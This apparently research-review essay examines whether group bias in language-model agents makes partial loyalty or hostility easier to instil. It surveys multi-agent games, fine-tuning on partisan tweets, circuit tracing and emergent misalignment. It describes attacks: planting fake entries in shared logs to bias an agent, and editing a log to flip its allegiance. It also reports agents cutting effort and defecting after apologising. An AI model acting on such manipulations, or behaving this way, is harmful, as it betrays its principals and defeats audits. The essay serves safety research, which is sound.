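GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, gave both sides five points in 590 of 592 replies when the agents produced their own history. A study that used only such histories would have found no group bias in Astra. But after a polarized history written by Chen, it showed 5.61 points of favouritism. Astra had apparently stayed fair because its agents started fair and then saw only fairness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, splitting points evenly when left alone and showing 5.74 points of favouritism after a polarized history. Claude Opus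 5.5 mostly didn't copy the polarized norm, showing 0.83 points of favouritism, although it favoured the other group after seeing its own group do so (−3.23). Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Training against partiality could explain the reluctance, but the experiment doesn't test its cause. Leng and Yuan (2024), whom Chen cites, reported that group effects grow with a model's capability, but the results for these three models are hard to reconcile with a simple version of that trend.

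### Learned disposition or conformity

Wang et al. and Lee think that the models learned from human text to favour their own group. If so, an agent that knows it is a Blue should favour other Blues by default, and a group label alone should give an attacker a starting point for training partial loyalty. Chen found no evidence of a fixed disposition and thinks the agents learned to go along with what others do.

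Neither account explains all the results. If models had a strong disposition to favour their own group, reversing the history should have weakened that favouritism less than it did. But the label alone still produced a small gap in most models when giving meant losing points, so they may have a weak disposition. Soffer and colleagues also tested arbitrary labels on agents that had never seen either group behave. Colour labels alone made these agents more likely to accept a wrong answer from their own group than from the other (16.4% against 4.2%), and a small difference remained when they reasoned first (8.0% against 4.8%). A bare label may more easily influence whether an agent believes someone than whether it gives up points for them.

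The two readings may also be more similar than they sound. Human writing contains many examples of groups helping their own members, of newcomers learning local customs and of people repaying kindness. A model could have learned all of these patterns, with the context determining which one it follows. This explanation resembles the account of human favouritism as conformity to group norms, and on present evidence it seems more likely than a fixed preference for whatever group the model belongs to.

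Comparing the polarized and reversed histories is the most useful way to test whether group bias makes hostility easier to instil. The polarized history pushes a model towards any built-in favouritism, and the reversed history pushes the same model against it. If that favouritism made an attacker's task much easier, the polarized history should have had a clearly larger effect. In 13 of the 18 models, the two effects differed in size by less than 1 point out of 10. They were 5.97 and 5.04 for gpt-4.1-mini, and 8.96 and 9.01 for GPT-5.6 Terra. It seems to have been about as easy to make these agents favour outsiders as insiders, although some models were close to the maximum in both directions, which could hide a difference.

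This is fairly good evidence that an attacker who controls what an agent sees doesn't need a pre-existing group bias. Suppose a purchasing agent reads a shared log before it chooses a supplier. Someone who can write to the log might add a few invented entries in which the company's other agents always favour one supplier and reject another. Chen's results suggest that many models would start to do the same. An honest administrator could add entries showing equal treatment, and the effect might be just as strong. None of this required training. The preference would probably disappear with the log, so an attacker who wanted it to last would have to train it into the weights, where built-in bias might matter more than it does in a prompt.

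The conformity account is a problem for anyone who wants a loyal agent. The strongest models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group, in Terra's case by almost 9 points out of 10. As with any loyalty based on reciprocity, a rival could win the agent over by being more generous than its principal. The principal might prevent this by controlling everything the agent sees, but the loyalty would then depend on how well the censorship worked.

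Chen's evidence also has limits. The paper is a recent preprint by one researcher, and each result is based on four to eight societies, although many of the effects are too large for this to be the main concern. Fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company. A more serious limit for questions about hostility is that agents could withhold points from outsiders but could not take points away, lie or sabotage. An agent that wished outsiders harm and one that did not could therefore both have given everything to their own side and received the same score.

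## How agents' loyalty holds under threat, betrayal and offers to leave

A partially loyal AI would be of little use if it stopped serving its principal as soon as the principal treated it badly or a rival made it an offer. Chen tested both possibilities on group loyalty by extending the point-sharing game beyond its tenth round. For each agent, Chen wrote several alternative versions of rounds 11 to 15 and added them to the log of the real rounds. One version was uneventful, and in others the agent's own group or the other group turned against it. Uneventful rounds followed, up to round 30 in some tests.

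At set stages, the agents divided ten points, which they could also keep, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group. Chen defines group identification as an agent's rating for its own group minus its rating for the other group, which gives a score between −6 and 6.

### Betrayal by the agent's own group

In the harshest test, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. The agent's identification with the group fell by 3 to 9 points. Chen reports that identification turned negative on all fifteen OpenAI models, although GPT-5.6 Sol and o4-mini ended the five rounds at about zero in the runs that tested repairs. Depending on the model, 58 to 100% of agents said they would leave.

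In societies with a third, neutral group, Chen also let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to change group. On 14 of the 15 models, 92 to 100% of the betrayed agents did so. On 13 of the models, no agent did so after uneventful rounds.

On 12 models, the agents also gave far less to members of their group who hadn't attacked them, with a drop of 8.8 points on GPT-5.6 Terra. On 13 models, they kept 8 or 9 of their ten points. The agents didn't switch their support to the other group or the neutral one, so the closest human equivalent is probably an employee who stops making an effort. Only agents on the three smallest models kept giving to a group they said they wanted to leave.

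When an agent saw members of its group persecute another member, its identification with the group fell about half as much as the victim's did. A principal who runs many agents and visibly mistreats one might therefore lose some loyalty from the others.

### Apology, restitution and reprimand

Without repair, identification was still negative three rounds after the persecution ended. Chen tried three repairs at round 16: the persecutors apologised, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table shows identification at round 30 for seven of the models.

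| Model | No repair | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, while apology and restitution worked about equally well. Giving recovered in a similar order. By round 30, Terra's favouritism towards its own group was 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after restitution and 9.3 after a reprimand.

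Chen argues that agents follow their group's norms and learn from a reprimand what the norm is. That's plausible, but the rest of the group had also gone along with the persecution, so a reprimand means that the bystanders have changed sides. An apology from the persecutors doesn't change what the bystanders did. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the reprimand come from new members who had no part in the persecution. If their reprimand worked just as well, Chen's explanation would look stronger.

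None of the repairs helped the persecutors themselves. In the strong models, victims still gave their persecutors about 0 of 10 points at round 30, even after an apology or the return of the points. This is a problem for partial loyalty because the principal may be a single person. A company might win back its agents by publicly disciplining an executive who had mistreated them, but the executive probably wouldn't regain their loyalty by apologising.

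Agents may also apologise and then carry on as before. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told pairs of agents running the same model how the last round had gone, let each apologise, and then had both choose again. After GPT-5.5 had defected against a cooperating partner and apologised, it cooperated 96% of the time and its partner 66%. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 48% and 21%. In 30 trials where one Mistral agent had exploited the other and neither knew of any earlier rounds, both apologised and then defected every time. Chen's persecutors behaved well after apologising because Chen had scripted the later rounds, so those results may show the effect of apologies in the best case.

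### Why a cheat's group escapes blame

The agents punished much more narrowly when one member of their group cheated. In this version, the agent learned that a groupmate had cheated in a tournament but had done nothing to the agent itself. On 14 of 15 models, the agents gave the cheater nothing, and 96 to 100% of them gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. Agents on every model also reported less pride in their group, but on 14 models their favouritism towards the rest of the group changed by less than 1 point.

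Chen thinks a single act changes one member's reputation, whereas agents infer a group's norm from repeated behaviour. On this view, cheating by one member is weak evidence about the others, while persecution by two members over five rounds, with everyone else going along, is strong evidence. In a group of four, the only groupmates the victim could give to were the two persecutors and the one member who had gone along.

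The group's response to the cheat fits this explanation. Identification recovered in several of the strong models when the group condemned the cheating, and fell further in most models when the group excused it. However, the betrayed agents were also victims, while the agents that learned about the cheat were only spectators. Agents that watched a persecution lost less identification, which suggests that being the victim accounts for part of the difference. Testing a version in which two members persecute the agent and the others object from the start would help show how large that part is.

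Blame is also more likely to spread to other teammates when agents aren't sure who is at fault. In an earlier experiment, *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) had teams of four assemble a password from four parts. An agent could pay a coin to check a part, and an agent that offered a wrong password died. One scripted teammate got its part wrong in the first game. In later games, GPT-5.1 spent 48% of its checks on that teammate, compared with 7% when it had no memory of earlier games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also focused on that teammate, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread their checks over the whole team.

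After two failures in a row, however, both Claude models used more than half of their checks on the culprit. The agents never saw directly who had made a mistake, so checking everyone may have been sensible. In the scandal, by contrast, they could read the cheat's name in the log.

### Persecution by the other group

In another of Chen's versions, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no general effect on favouritism, although an outside enemy often brings people together. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. However, several of the stronger models were already giving only to their own side, so they had little room to become more partial.

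The agents' statements about leaving poorly predicted whether they left. With only two groups, leaving meant joining the persecutors, and almost no agent said it would leave. When Chen added a neutral third group, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Sol, Astra and o3 agents still never said they would leave. But when Chen let agents pay to leave, every GPT-4.1 and Astra agent did, as did 30 to 72% of agents on the larger GPT-5 models, o3 and o4-mini. Most of those who left joined the neutral group.

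Astra is the strangest case, because its identification with its group rose by 4.5 points under this kind of persecution. Its agents may have sincerely favoured their group, in whatever sense that applies to a model, and still been willing to give up 3 points to avoid being robbed again. Whether or not they were sincere, an auditor who only asked them about their loyalty would have misjudged what they would do.

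### Offers and invitations

Chen next gave agents a reason to leave their group that didn't involve persecution. Three groups of four started with very different amounts of wealth, which every agent could see. After ten rounds, each agent could move to another group for free. With eight of the fifteen models, no agent moved, and with six more, at most 10% did. Even agents in the poorest group nearly always stayed, usually explaining that the other members had repaid their support.

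The experiment didn't really test Chen's conclusion that a formed group "cannot be bought". Agents would have kept their own wealth if they moved, so joining the rich group wouldn't have made them rich. A fairer test of bribery would pay the agent to leave and increase the payment until it accepted.

Agents running weaker models accepted invitations to leave much more often. When the richest other group invited them, 100% of gpt-4o-mini agents and 93% of GPT-4o agents moved, as did about half of gpt-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 agents. Only 0 to 3% of agents on several of the stronger models, including Terra and GPT-5.4, accepted, and 0 to 2% on the three Claude models. But in the earlier three-group experiment, 24 to 80% of agents that nobody had persecuted accepted a standing invitation from the neutral group, so resistance may depend on the setting as well as the model.

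Chen then wrote continuations in which each agent had changed group, regardless of what it had chosen. On 14 of 15 models, agents dividing points between strangers favoured their new group over their old one. Agents running Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 mostly said they still belonged with their old group, even though they gave more to the new one. Some models, including Astra and o3, also kept rewarding old groupmates who had been generous to them. An attacker who can edit an agent's log may therefore be able to change which group it favours, at least among strangers, by recording that it has already changed sides, without having to persuade it to defect.

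### Hostility under threat

Chen's agents could not attack outsiders. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) gave their agents more freedom in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. They put 25 agents with different personas in a virtual town, randomly assigned them to Group A or Group B, and let them plan, move around and talk for three simulated days. They also repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memories about whether it felt threatened by the other group. These threats could be "realistic" (to safety or resources) or "symbolic" (to values or traditions). They ran the simulation 40 times, ten for each combination of threats.

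Another model labelled the agents' actions as hostile or not. In a regression on the hourly rate of hostile actions, the coefficient was 0.33 for realistic threat and 0.16 for symbolic threat, and symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was present. Friendly or neutral contact with the other group was followed by less hostility in the next hour (−0.46), but the agents chose their own contacts, so the contact may not have caused the lower hostility. Realistic threat also mattered more than symbolic threat in a further 160 runs that varied the groups' sizes and whether they lived apart.

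This is better evidence of out-group hostility than any result from Chen's game, and it fits Brewer's view that threat can turn in-group love into hate. But repeating a statement such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" with every decision comes close to giving an instruction. The experiment also didn't test threats from individuals without a group, so we can't tell whether the group labels made hostility easier to produce or whether the agents would have been hostile to anyone they supposedly feared.

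The choice of model also matters. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small, which has relatively light safety training, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed the hostility or refused to produce it in early tests. An attacker who started from one of those two models would first have to overcome that restraint. Watching for hateful language might not give an auditor much warning, because in-group bias, not hateful language, predicted later hostile actions in the town.

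### Agents that choose their own sides

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discuss a political issue and choose whom to talk to, without assigning them to groups. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. Between 48.5% and 88.3% of conversations took place within one camp, and agents described members of their own camp more warmly.

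The agents had instructions to defend their opinions and persuade others, which may have pushed them apart, although nobody told them to favour their own camp. Other simulations have ended in agreement. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) also describes agents as reaching consensus spontaneously.

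How polarized agents become seems to depend a lot on whom they hear from. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated a different echo-chamber simulation with current models and found much less polarization when agents saw opposing views than when they saw similar ones. Piao and colleagues, however, had found that contact with opponents could sometimes make agents more extreme.

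A principal's agents may form camps unrelated to the principal's interests, or split over how they view humans. Hashemi and Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), analysed seven million posts and interactions from 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for language models. The agents that posted about humans fell into two clusters, one strongly favourable to them and the other strongly unfavourable. These agents have backstories, so some of the hostility may come from the characters they were playing.

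### Loyalty to someone who gives orders

Chen's agents would be hard for a single leader to rely on, especially if they ran on the stronger models, which judge individuals more by their records than by their group. A leader who cheated might lose the agents' support even if they stayed attached to the organisation. But a leader who shared the gains and controlled what the agents read might keep the support of most of them. On Terra, a cheat who shared the prize with the group received 5.6 points instead of none. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share of agents that paid to disavow the cheat fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3.

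The comparison is limited because, as in the experiments on people, nobody gave the models orders or asked them to keep secrets. Giving points is also a poor measure of service. After a groupmate won a tournament, GPT-4.1's gift to the winner fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points, and models that cut their gifts explained that the winner needed the points less. We wouldn't call an assistant disloyal for giving its employer less money after the employer was promoted, but we might if it worked less hard.

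The agents' loyalty also came from a log of a few dozen events, so it's not surprising that a few more events could undo it. Loyalty that an attacker trained into the weights might be much less sensitive to the principal's behavior. Chatbots, for example, generally keep helping users who are rude to them, presumably because developers trained them to. A researcher could test this by training a model to serve one named person, showing it a log in which that person repeatedly cheats it, and measuring whether its help gets worse.

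## Fine-tuning experiments and what they change inside the model

Few researchers have trained group bias into a model's weights and then measured it, and the main experiment used small models that are now several years old.

### Training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of twelve models, one on tweets by US Republicans and the other on tweets by US Democrats. The models came from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families and had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Each copy made a single pass through its tweets and learned only to predict the next word, with no instruction to praise or attack anyone. The team then repeated the "We are" and "They are" test.

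Before fine-tuning, the odds of being positive were 1.86 times as high for "we" sentences as for "they" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 1.83 times as high for "they" sentences as for "we" sentences. After fine-tuning, these ratios rose to 4.61 and 6.50. If 20% of a model's "we" sentences are negative, a ratio of 1.83 means about 31% of its "they" sentences are negative, and 6.50 means about 62% are.

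We can't tell from a ratio which kind of sentence changed. The preprint by Hu and colleagues gives sentence counts for the original models. Combining these with coefficients from a regression in the paper gives rough figures for the fine-tuned models.

| | "We" positive | "We" negative | "They" positive | "They" negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47% | 11% | 32% | 19% |
| After fine-tuning (estimated) | 47% | 21% | 16% | 63% |

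On these figures, the models became no more favourable towards "us", and their favouritism ratio more than doubled because they became much less favourable towards "them". "We" sentences also became negative about twice as often, presumably because partisans complain a lot on Twitter. Hu and colleagues summarise the result as models becoming roughly five times more hostile to a general out-group, but the size of the change depends on the measure. The hostility ratio rose by a factor of 3.6, and the share of "they" sentences that were negative by a factor of 3.3.

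Most research on people has found favouritism more easily than hostility, but these models learned almost the opposite. Fine-tuning on text that people post in public can be enough to make a small model hostile, so an attacker may not need hostile examples written for the purpose.

That doesn't show that existing group bias made the training easier, which would require comparing models that start with different amounts of bias. A rough comparison is possible between the BLOOMZ models, which are instruction-tuned versions of BLOOM, and the GPT-2 models. Before the partisan training, the BLOOMZ models had hostility ratios between 1.13 and 1.42, none of them significant at the study's threshold, while the GPT-2 models had ratios between 1.80 and 2.45. If existing bias helped a lot, the training should have affected BLOOMZ less. But Hu and colleagues found that it affected all the models in much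 the same way and almost eliminated the differences in how often they wrote negative sentences.

I would count this as weak evidence against the ease claim.

This evidence is weak because every model was trained on the full set of tweets, which may have been far more than any of them needed. A difference might have appeared after the first few hundred tweets, but nobody measured the models at that stage.

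The twelve models are also old, and none had anything like the safety training of a current chatbot. Liu et al. and Prama et al. gave newer models similar sentences to complete, but neither team repeated the partisan training. It might take more tweets to change a current assistant because of its safety training, or fewer because larger models generally need fewer examples to pick up a pattern.

### Removing praise and insults from the tweets

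Hu and colleagues next tried to identify which tweets were responsible. They split the tweets into sentences, selected those with words such as "we" or "they", and used an automatic tool to label each one positive, negative or neutral. They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the data. One version was complete, and in the other six they kept half or none of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both.

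Keeping half made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced both biases further, and removing all of both kinds brought them back to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, with favouritism close to zero. The remaining partisan tweets mostly didn't bring out contempt for opponents, which we might have expected them to do if GPT-2 had already associated partisanship with that contempt. However, the remaining "they" sentences were all neutral or positive, so they also trained the model to speak calmly about "them". A model of this size may also not have much of a concept of a partisan.

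Surprisingly, removing praise for "us" also lowers hostility to "them". The model may link the two, so that training it to praise its own side also makes it more hostile to the other. If so, an attacker could train hostility with material that looks like harmless team spirit.

The hostility ratio may fall because of how it is calculated, since it compares "they" sentences with "we" sentences. Suppose 62% of "they" sentences and 20% of "we" sentences are negative, which gives an odds ratio of about 6.5. If the training data contains no praise for "us", a larger share of the model's "we" sentences will be neutral or negative. If the negative share rose to 30%, the ratio would drop to about 3.8, even though 62% of "they" sentences would still be negative.

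Some sentences also express both favouritism and hostility. "We will protect your healthcare from them" is positive in tone and contains both pronouns, so removing it removes a little hostility along with the praise. A researcher could separate these explanations by reporting how many "they" sentences were negative in each version, instead of only the ratio. Until someone does, the experiment is poor evidence that favouritism and hostility are linked inside the model.

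The result is more useful to defenders. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could filter the customers' training data in a similar way, though partial filtering apparently achieves little. Filtering wouldn't help with open-weight models.

### Groups that the test didn't name

After training on Republican tweets, GPT-2 completed one "They are" prompt with "the evil Democrats who have failed America." This doesn't show that the model's hostility was limited to Democrats, because the prompt didn't name a group and a model trained on tweets about Democrats will naturally write about them. The model was not tested on prompts about other groups, such as Canadians, Muslims or football fans.

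The other openings that Hu and colleagues tried, such as "They typically" and "They believe", also name no group, so the study can't show whether the hostility was contained. One completion from the Democratic model, "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters", hints that it may not have been, because "they" must be some other group. But one sentence is very little evidence.

We also don't know how the Republican model would describe Republicans. The "we" in its sentences might be a party, a family or a company, as in the original GPT-2. An attacker who wanted a model to be loyal to a named party would care about how the model describes that party at least as much as about the insults.

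Both gaps would be easy to fill. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the same tweets and have it complete sentences about Democrats, Republicans, several unrelated groups and an invented one such as the Danireans. If only the sentences about Democrats became colder, that would be decent evidence that the change in the model's writing is limited to Democrats, but not that any change in its behavior is.

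### Spillover from one topic to others

There is better evidence about whether opinions spread from one topic to another. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), by Kai Chen and colleagues, describes fine-tuning models on answers with a consistent left-wing or right-wing slant and then testing them on other political topics. A small number of slanted examples was enough to change a model's leaning, even on topics with no obvious connection to the one it was trained on.

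This makes sense if the model has learned which opinions go together. In American writing, someone who wants less immigration is more likely than average to oppose gun control, so training a model on the first view could also make it more likely to express the second. Marks and colleagues' account of personas also predicts this, because the training examples fit a conservative better than a person with one isolated opinion.

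An attacker may be able to give a model a whole outlook by training it on a few examples about one topic. But that outlook would include any parts that might expose the plan. For example, if a company trained its assistant to disparage one environmental regulator, the assistant might also become sceptical of vaccines, and customers would probably notice that before they noticed the bias against the regulator.

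However, a model can oppose a policy without treating its supporters any worse, and an attacker's intended victims may not correspond to any political camp. Spillover along familiar political lines is also fairly predictable, so a careful attacker could test for it and add correcting examples. A change that spread to unrelated behaviour, as in emergent misalignment, would worry the attacker more.

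### Training the bias out

Fine-tuning can also reduce group bias, and reductions are as relevant as increases to how easily training can shift that bias. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

In their preprint, Hu and colleagues used the same prompt to test versions of Tulu 2, a family of open chat models, trained with and without DPO. The comparison is useful, though they don't discuss it at length.

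| Model | Favouritism ratio without DPO | Favouritism ratio with DPO | Hostility ratio without DPO | Hostility ratio with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 1.27 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 1.53 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 1.63 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Favouritism disappeared after DPO in the two larger models, although ordinary instruction tuning had generally not changed it. In the smallest model, both ratios went up. Nobody designed this training to reduce group bias, so any effect was probably a side effect of what raters liked. With a couple of thousand sentences per model, some of the change will also be due to chance.

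Prama and colleagues designed a method called ingroup–outgroup neutralization (ION), which combines instruction fine-tuning with DPO. They report that it reduced the difference in sentiment between text about "us" and text about "them" by up to 69%. Even in the best case, nearly a third of the gap remained. The gap can narrow because text about "us" becomes less positive or because text about "them" becomes more positive.

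A model can also write in an even tone about two groups and still serve one of them worse. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, covert political bias, in which models treat matching topics from opposing political sides differently. The paper sorts the techniques involved into seven categories. One of its two measures compares the rhetoric and framing a model uses for each side. This is closer to a test for partial loyalty than a count of positive sentences, because it keeps the kind of request the same and changes which side the request favours. Training for consistency might therefore make a model harder to turn against one side, provided the topic pairs include the side an attacker targets, which pairs drawn from American political disputes wouldn't do if the target were a rival company.

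Researchers could also use ION to test whether in-group bias makes partial loyalty easier to train. They could train the same hostility into two versions of a model, one from before debiasing and one from after, and compare how easily each learns it.

### Tracing the bias through the network

Behavioural tests can't show whether training removes a bias or only covers it up. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) looks inside four base models: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

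A model of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each word. Each of these parts sends its output to later parts, and each such connection is called an edge. By the team's count, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3 8B has 542,257.

The team used edge attribution patching to find the edges that mattered. They gave the model a prompt such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and calculated a score, the total probability of happy next words minus that of unhappy ones. They then ran the model again with "abc" in place of "liberals". In principle, one could replace a single edge's signal from the first run with its signal from the second and see how much the score changed. A large change would mean that the edge carried information that mattered to the score.

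Doing this half a million times would be slow, so the method estimates the result instead:

importance of an edge = | gradient × (signal from original prompt − signal from altered prompt) |

The gradient measures how much the score would change if the receiving part's input changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two signals approximates the effect of every edge at once. The estimate is least accurate when the signals differ a lot, because the effect may not grow in proportion to the change.

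The prompts covered 165 identities, from Republicans and Catholics to nurses and cricket fans, in four sentence patterns. The important edges were mostly in the middle and later layers. Prama and colleagues compared the 300 most important edges for "we" prompts with the top 300 for "they" prompts. They also replaced the signals along the top 1% of edges and measured the effect on the bias score and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active edges.

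| Model | Overlap of "we" and "they" edges | Fall in bias score: top edges | Fall in bias score: random edges | Fall on HellaSwag: top edges | Fall on HellaSwag: random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76% | 3% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 69% | 15% | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 26% | 6% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 54% | 50% |

Two random sets of 300 edges would overlap by less than 1%, so the models use some of the same connections for both. Prama and colleagues suggest that larger models separate the two more, but size doesn't explain the trend well. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B are nearly the same size, yet their overlaps are 51% and 33%. How Meta trained them is a more likely cause. The number of edges doesn't explain the trend either, since GPT-2 Large has the most edges and the second-highest overlap. Prama and colleagues also warn against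 treating results from four models as a general trend.

If favouritism and hostility depend on partly separate mechanisms inside the model, that would fit the finding that instruction tuning lowers hostility without much effect on favouritism. It would also mean that an attacker couldn't count on producing one by training the other.

The evidence that the bias sits in a small part of the network is mixed. Removing the top 5% of edges eliminated at least 90% of the total estimated importance in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, but replacing the signals along those edges lowered the bias score by only 6% in GPT-2 Small and 35% in Llama-3. Either the estimates were poor or the rest of the network made up for the loss.

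Disabling the edges damaged the models badly, but disabling random edges did about as much damage. One per cent of Llama-3's edges is more than 5,000 connections, and few models would work well after losing that many, wherever they were. Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability, but the experiment doesn't show that it is more entangled than anything else the model has learned. It does show that disabling edges is a hopeless way to remove bias.

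A more basic problem is that the circuits may not be circuits for in-group bias. A higher score means more positive next words, and in all four models "they" prompts scored higher than "we" prompts (0.246 against 0.175 in Llama-2, for example). Taken at face value, the models were not more negative about "them" in the next token, which is where the team measured the edges. The expected bias did appear when the models wrote 30 tokens, but the team didn't trace edges for those longer passages. Their main analysis also changed the identity in the prompt, not the pronoun, so the edges it found carry the difference between "liberals" and "abc". Those edges may have more to do with the model's information about liberals than with in-group bias.

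### How fine-tuning rearranges the edges

The same team repeated the analysis after fine-tuning the models in two ways. One was ION, and the other was training on the complete works of Shakespeare, which served as a control because they have nothing to do with the identities in the prompts.

In GPT-2 Small, 98% of the important edges were the same after ION. If ION made this model less biased, it did so without replacing most of those edges, perhaps by changing the strength of the signals along them. A bias weakened in this way might be easy for someone else to strengthen again. The before-and-after comparison suggested above would test that too.

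Larger models changed more, and in ways that are hard to interpret. After ION, none of Llama-3's top "we" edges were the same, yet 84% of the edges in its combined "we" and "they" circuit were. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare replaced 90% of the top "they" edges in GPT-2 Large and 98% of the top "we" edges in Llama-2. Many edges probably have similar importance, so a small change to the weights changes their ranking. This is more likely than Shakespeare having rebuilt the models' attitudes to their own group. The team didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, which would have shown how much the ranking normally changes.

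Whatever the cause, this makes it harder to audit a model by watching particular edges. An auditor who mapped the edges before an update would have to map them again afterwards, and couldn't treat a change as a sign of tampering. An attacker who edited specific edges by hand would also struggle to keep the edit in place through the developer's next round of training.

### A direction for political views

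Patterns spread across many numbers may be more stable than individual edges. In *Linear representations of political perspective emerge in large language models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for such patterns. When a model processes a word, each attention head produces a list of numbers. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the list, and the weighted sum gives a single score.

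In one study, researchers had three open chat models write in the voices of different US lawmakers, then fitted weights to the output of each attention head to predict the lawmaker's position on a standard left–right scale. Some heads, mostly in the middle layers, predicted it well. Although fitted only to politicians, the same weights also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated them. Shifting the heads' outputs along the direction defined by these weights made the models write more liberal or more conservative text.

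This is the best evidence so far for a structure that training could reuse. The same left–right scale works for both people and newspapers, and changing a model's position on it changes what the model writes. The scale would also explain why training on slanted answers about one topic affects answers on others, since moving the model along the scale would shift its opinions on everything that depends on it.

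But the scale represents political outlook, not loyalty. A model that writes like a conservative senator isn't necessarily working for that senator, and it may be civil to liberals. The scale also makes it harder to limit an attack to one politician, because lawmakers with similar views sit close together on it. An attacker who used it to turn a model against one politician would probably turn the model against that politician's allies too, and perhaps against some of the attacker's own.

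### Whether there is a group structure to reuse

The substrate claim requires that some part of the model already handles "us" and "them" in general, so that an attacker only has to supply a new target. A model can have a group bias without having such a part.

None of the experiments looked for this directly. Prama and colleagues averaged over all 165 identities, so their circuits could combine edges for political parties with quite different edges for football fans. The political direction is general only within American politics. Even the basic bias depends a lot on context. Base models showed roughly equal hostility and favouritism with the bare prompt, but much more hostility than favouritism when Hu and colleagues placed "They are" in the middle of a chat transcript. They suspected that negative remarks in the transcripts were responsible.

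A more direct test would find the edges or the direction that carries hostility to one group and check whether changing them also changes how the model treats a second, unrelated group. If hostility to every group depends on the same edges or direction, an attacker should find it easy to start training the model against one target but hard to keep the hostility from spreading to other groups. If each group has its own, the hostility should be easier to contain, but what the model has already learned would save the attacker little work on a new target.

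An attacker who wanted both would need the model to have a general capacity for hostility and a separate, replaceable record of its target. This is plausible, since a model can write a complaint about any company it is given without confusing one company with another. But writing about a target named in a prompt is easier than remembering a target permanently. Of the experiments discussed here, the one using partisan tweets comes closest to testing permanent memory of a target.

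## Whether hostility trained toward one target spreads

Most of the evidence on whether trained hostility spreads comes from experiments that weren't about groups. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. Hostility trained toward one group might spread in the same way.

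### From insecure code to broad harm

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how such a model begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The training examples contained only code and, as Quanta Magazine (2025) notes, no suggestion that AI should enslave humans or that Hitler would make a good dinner guest.

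Most answers were still harmless. Betley and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this standard, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected. The rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, and even that would be hard to hide in a widely used product.

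In a control experiment, the examples presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the code alone didn't cause the misalignment. What the examples implied about the writer's intentions seems to have mattered, because writing vulnerable code for a class is helpful, unlike slipping it into a customer's program.

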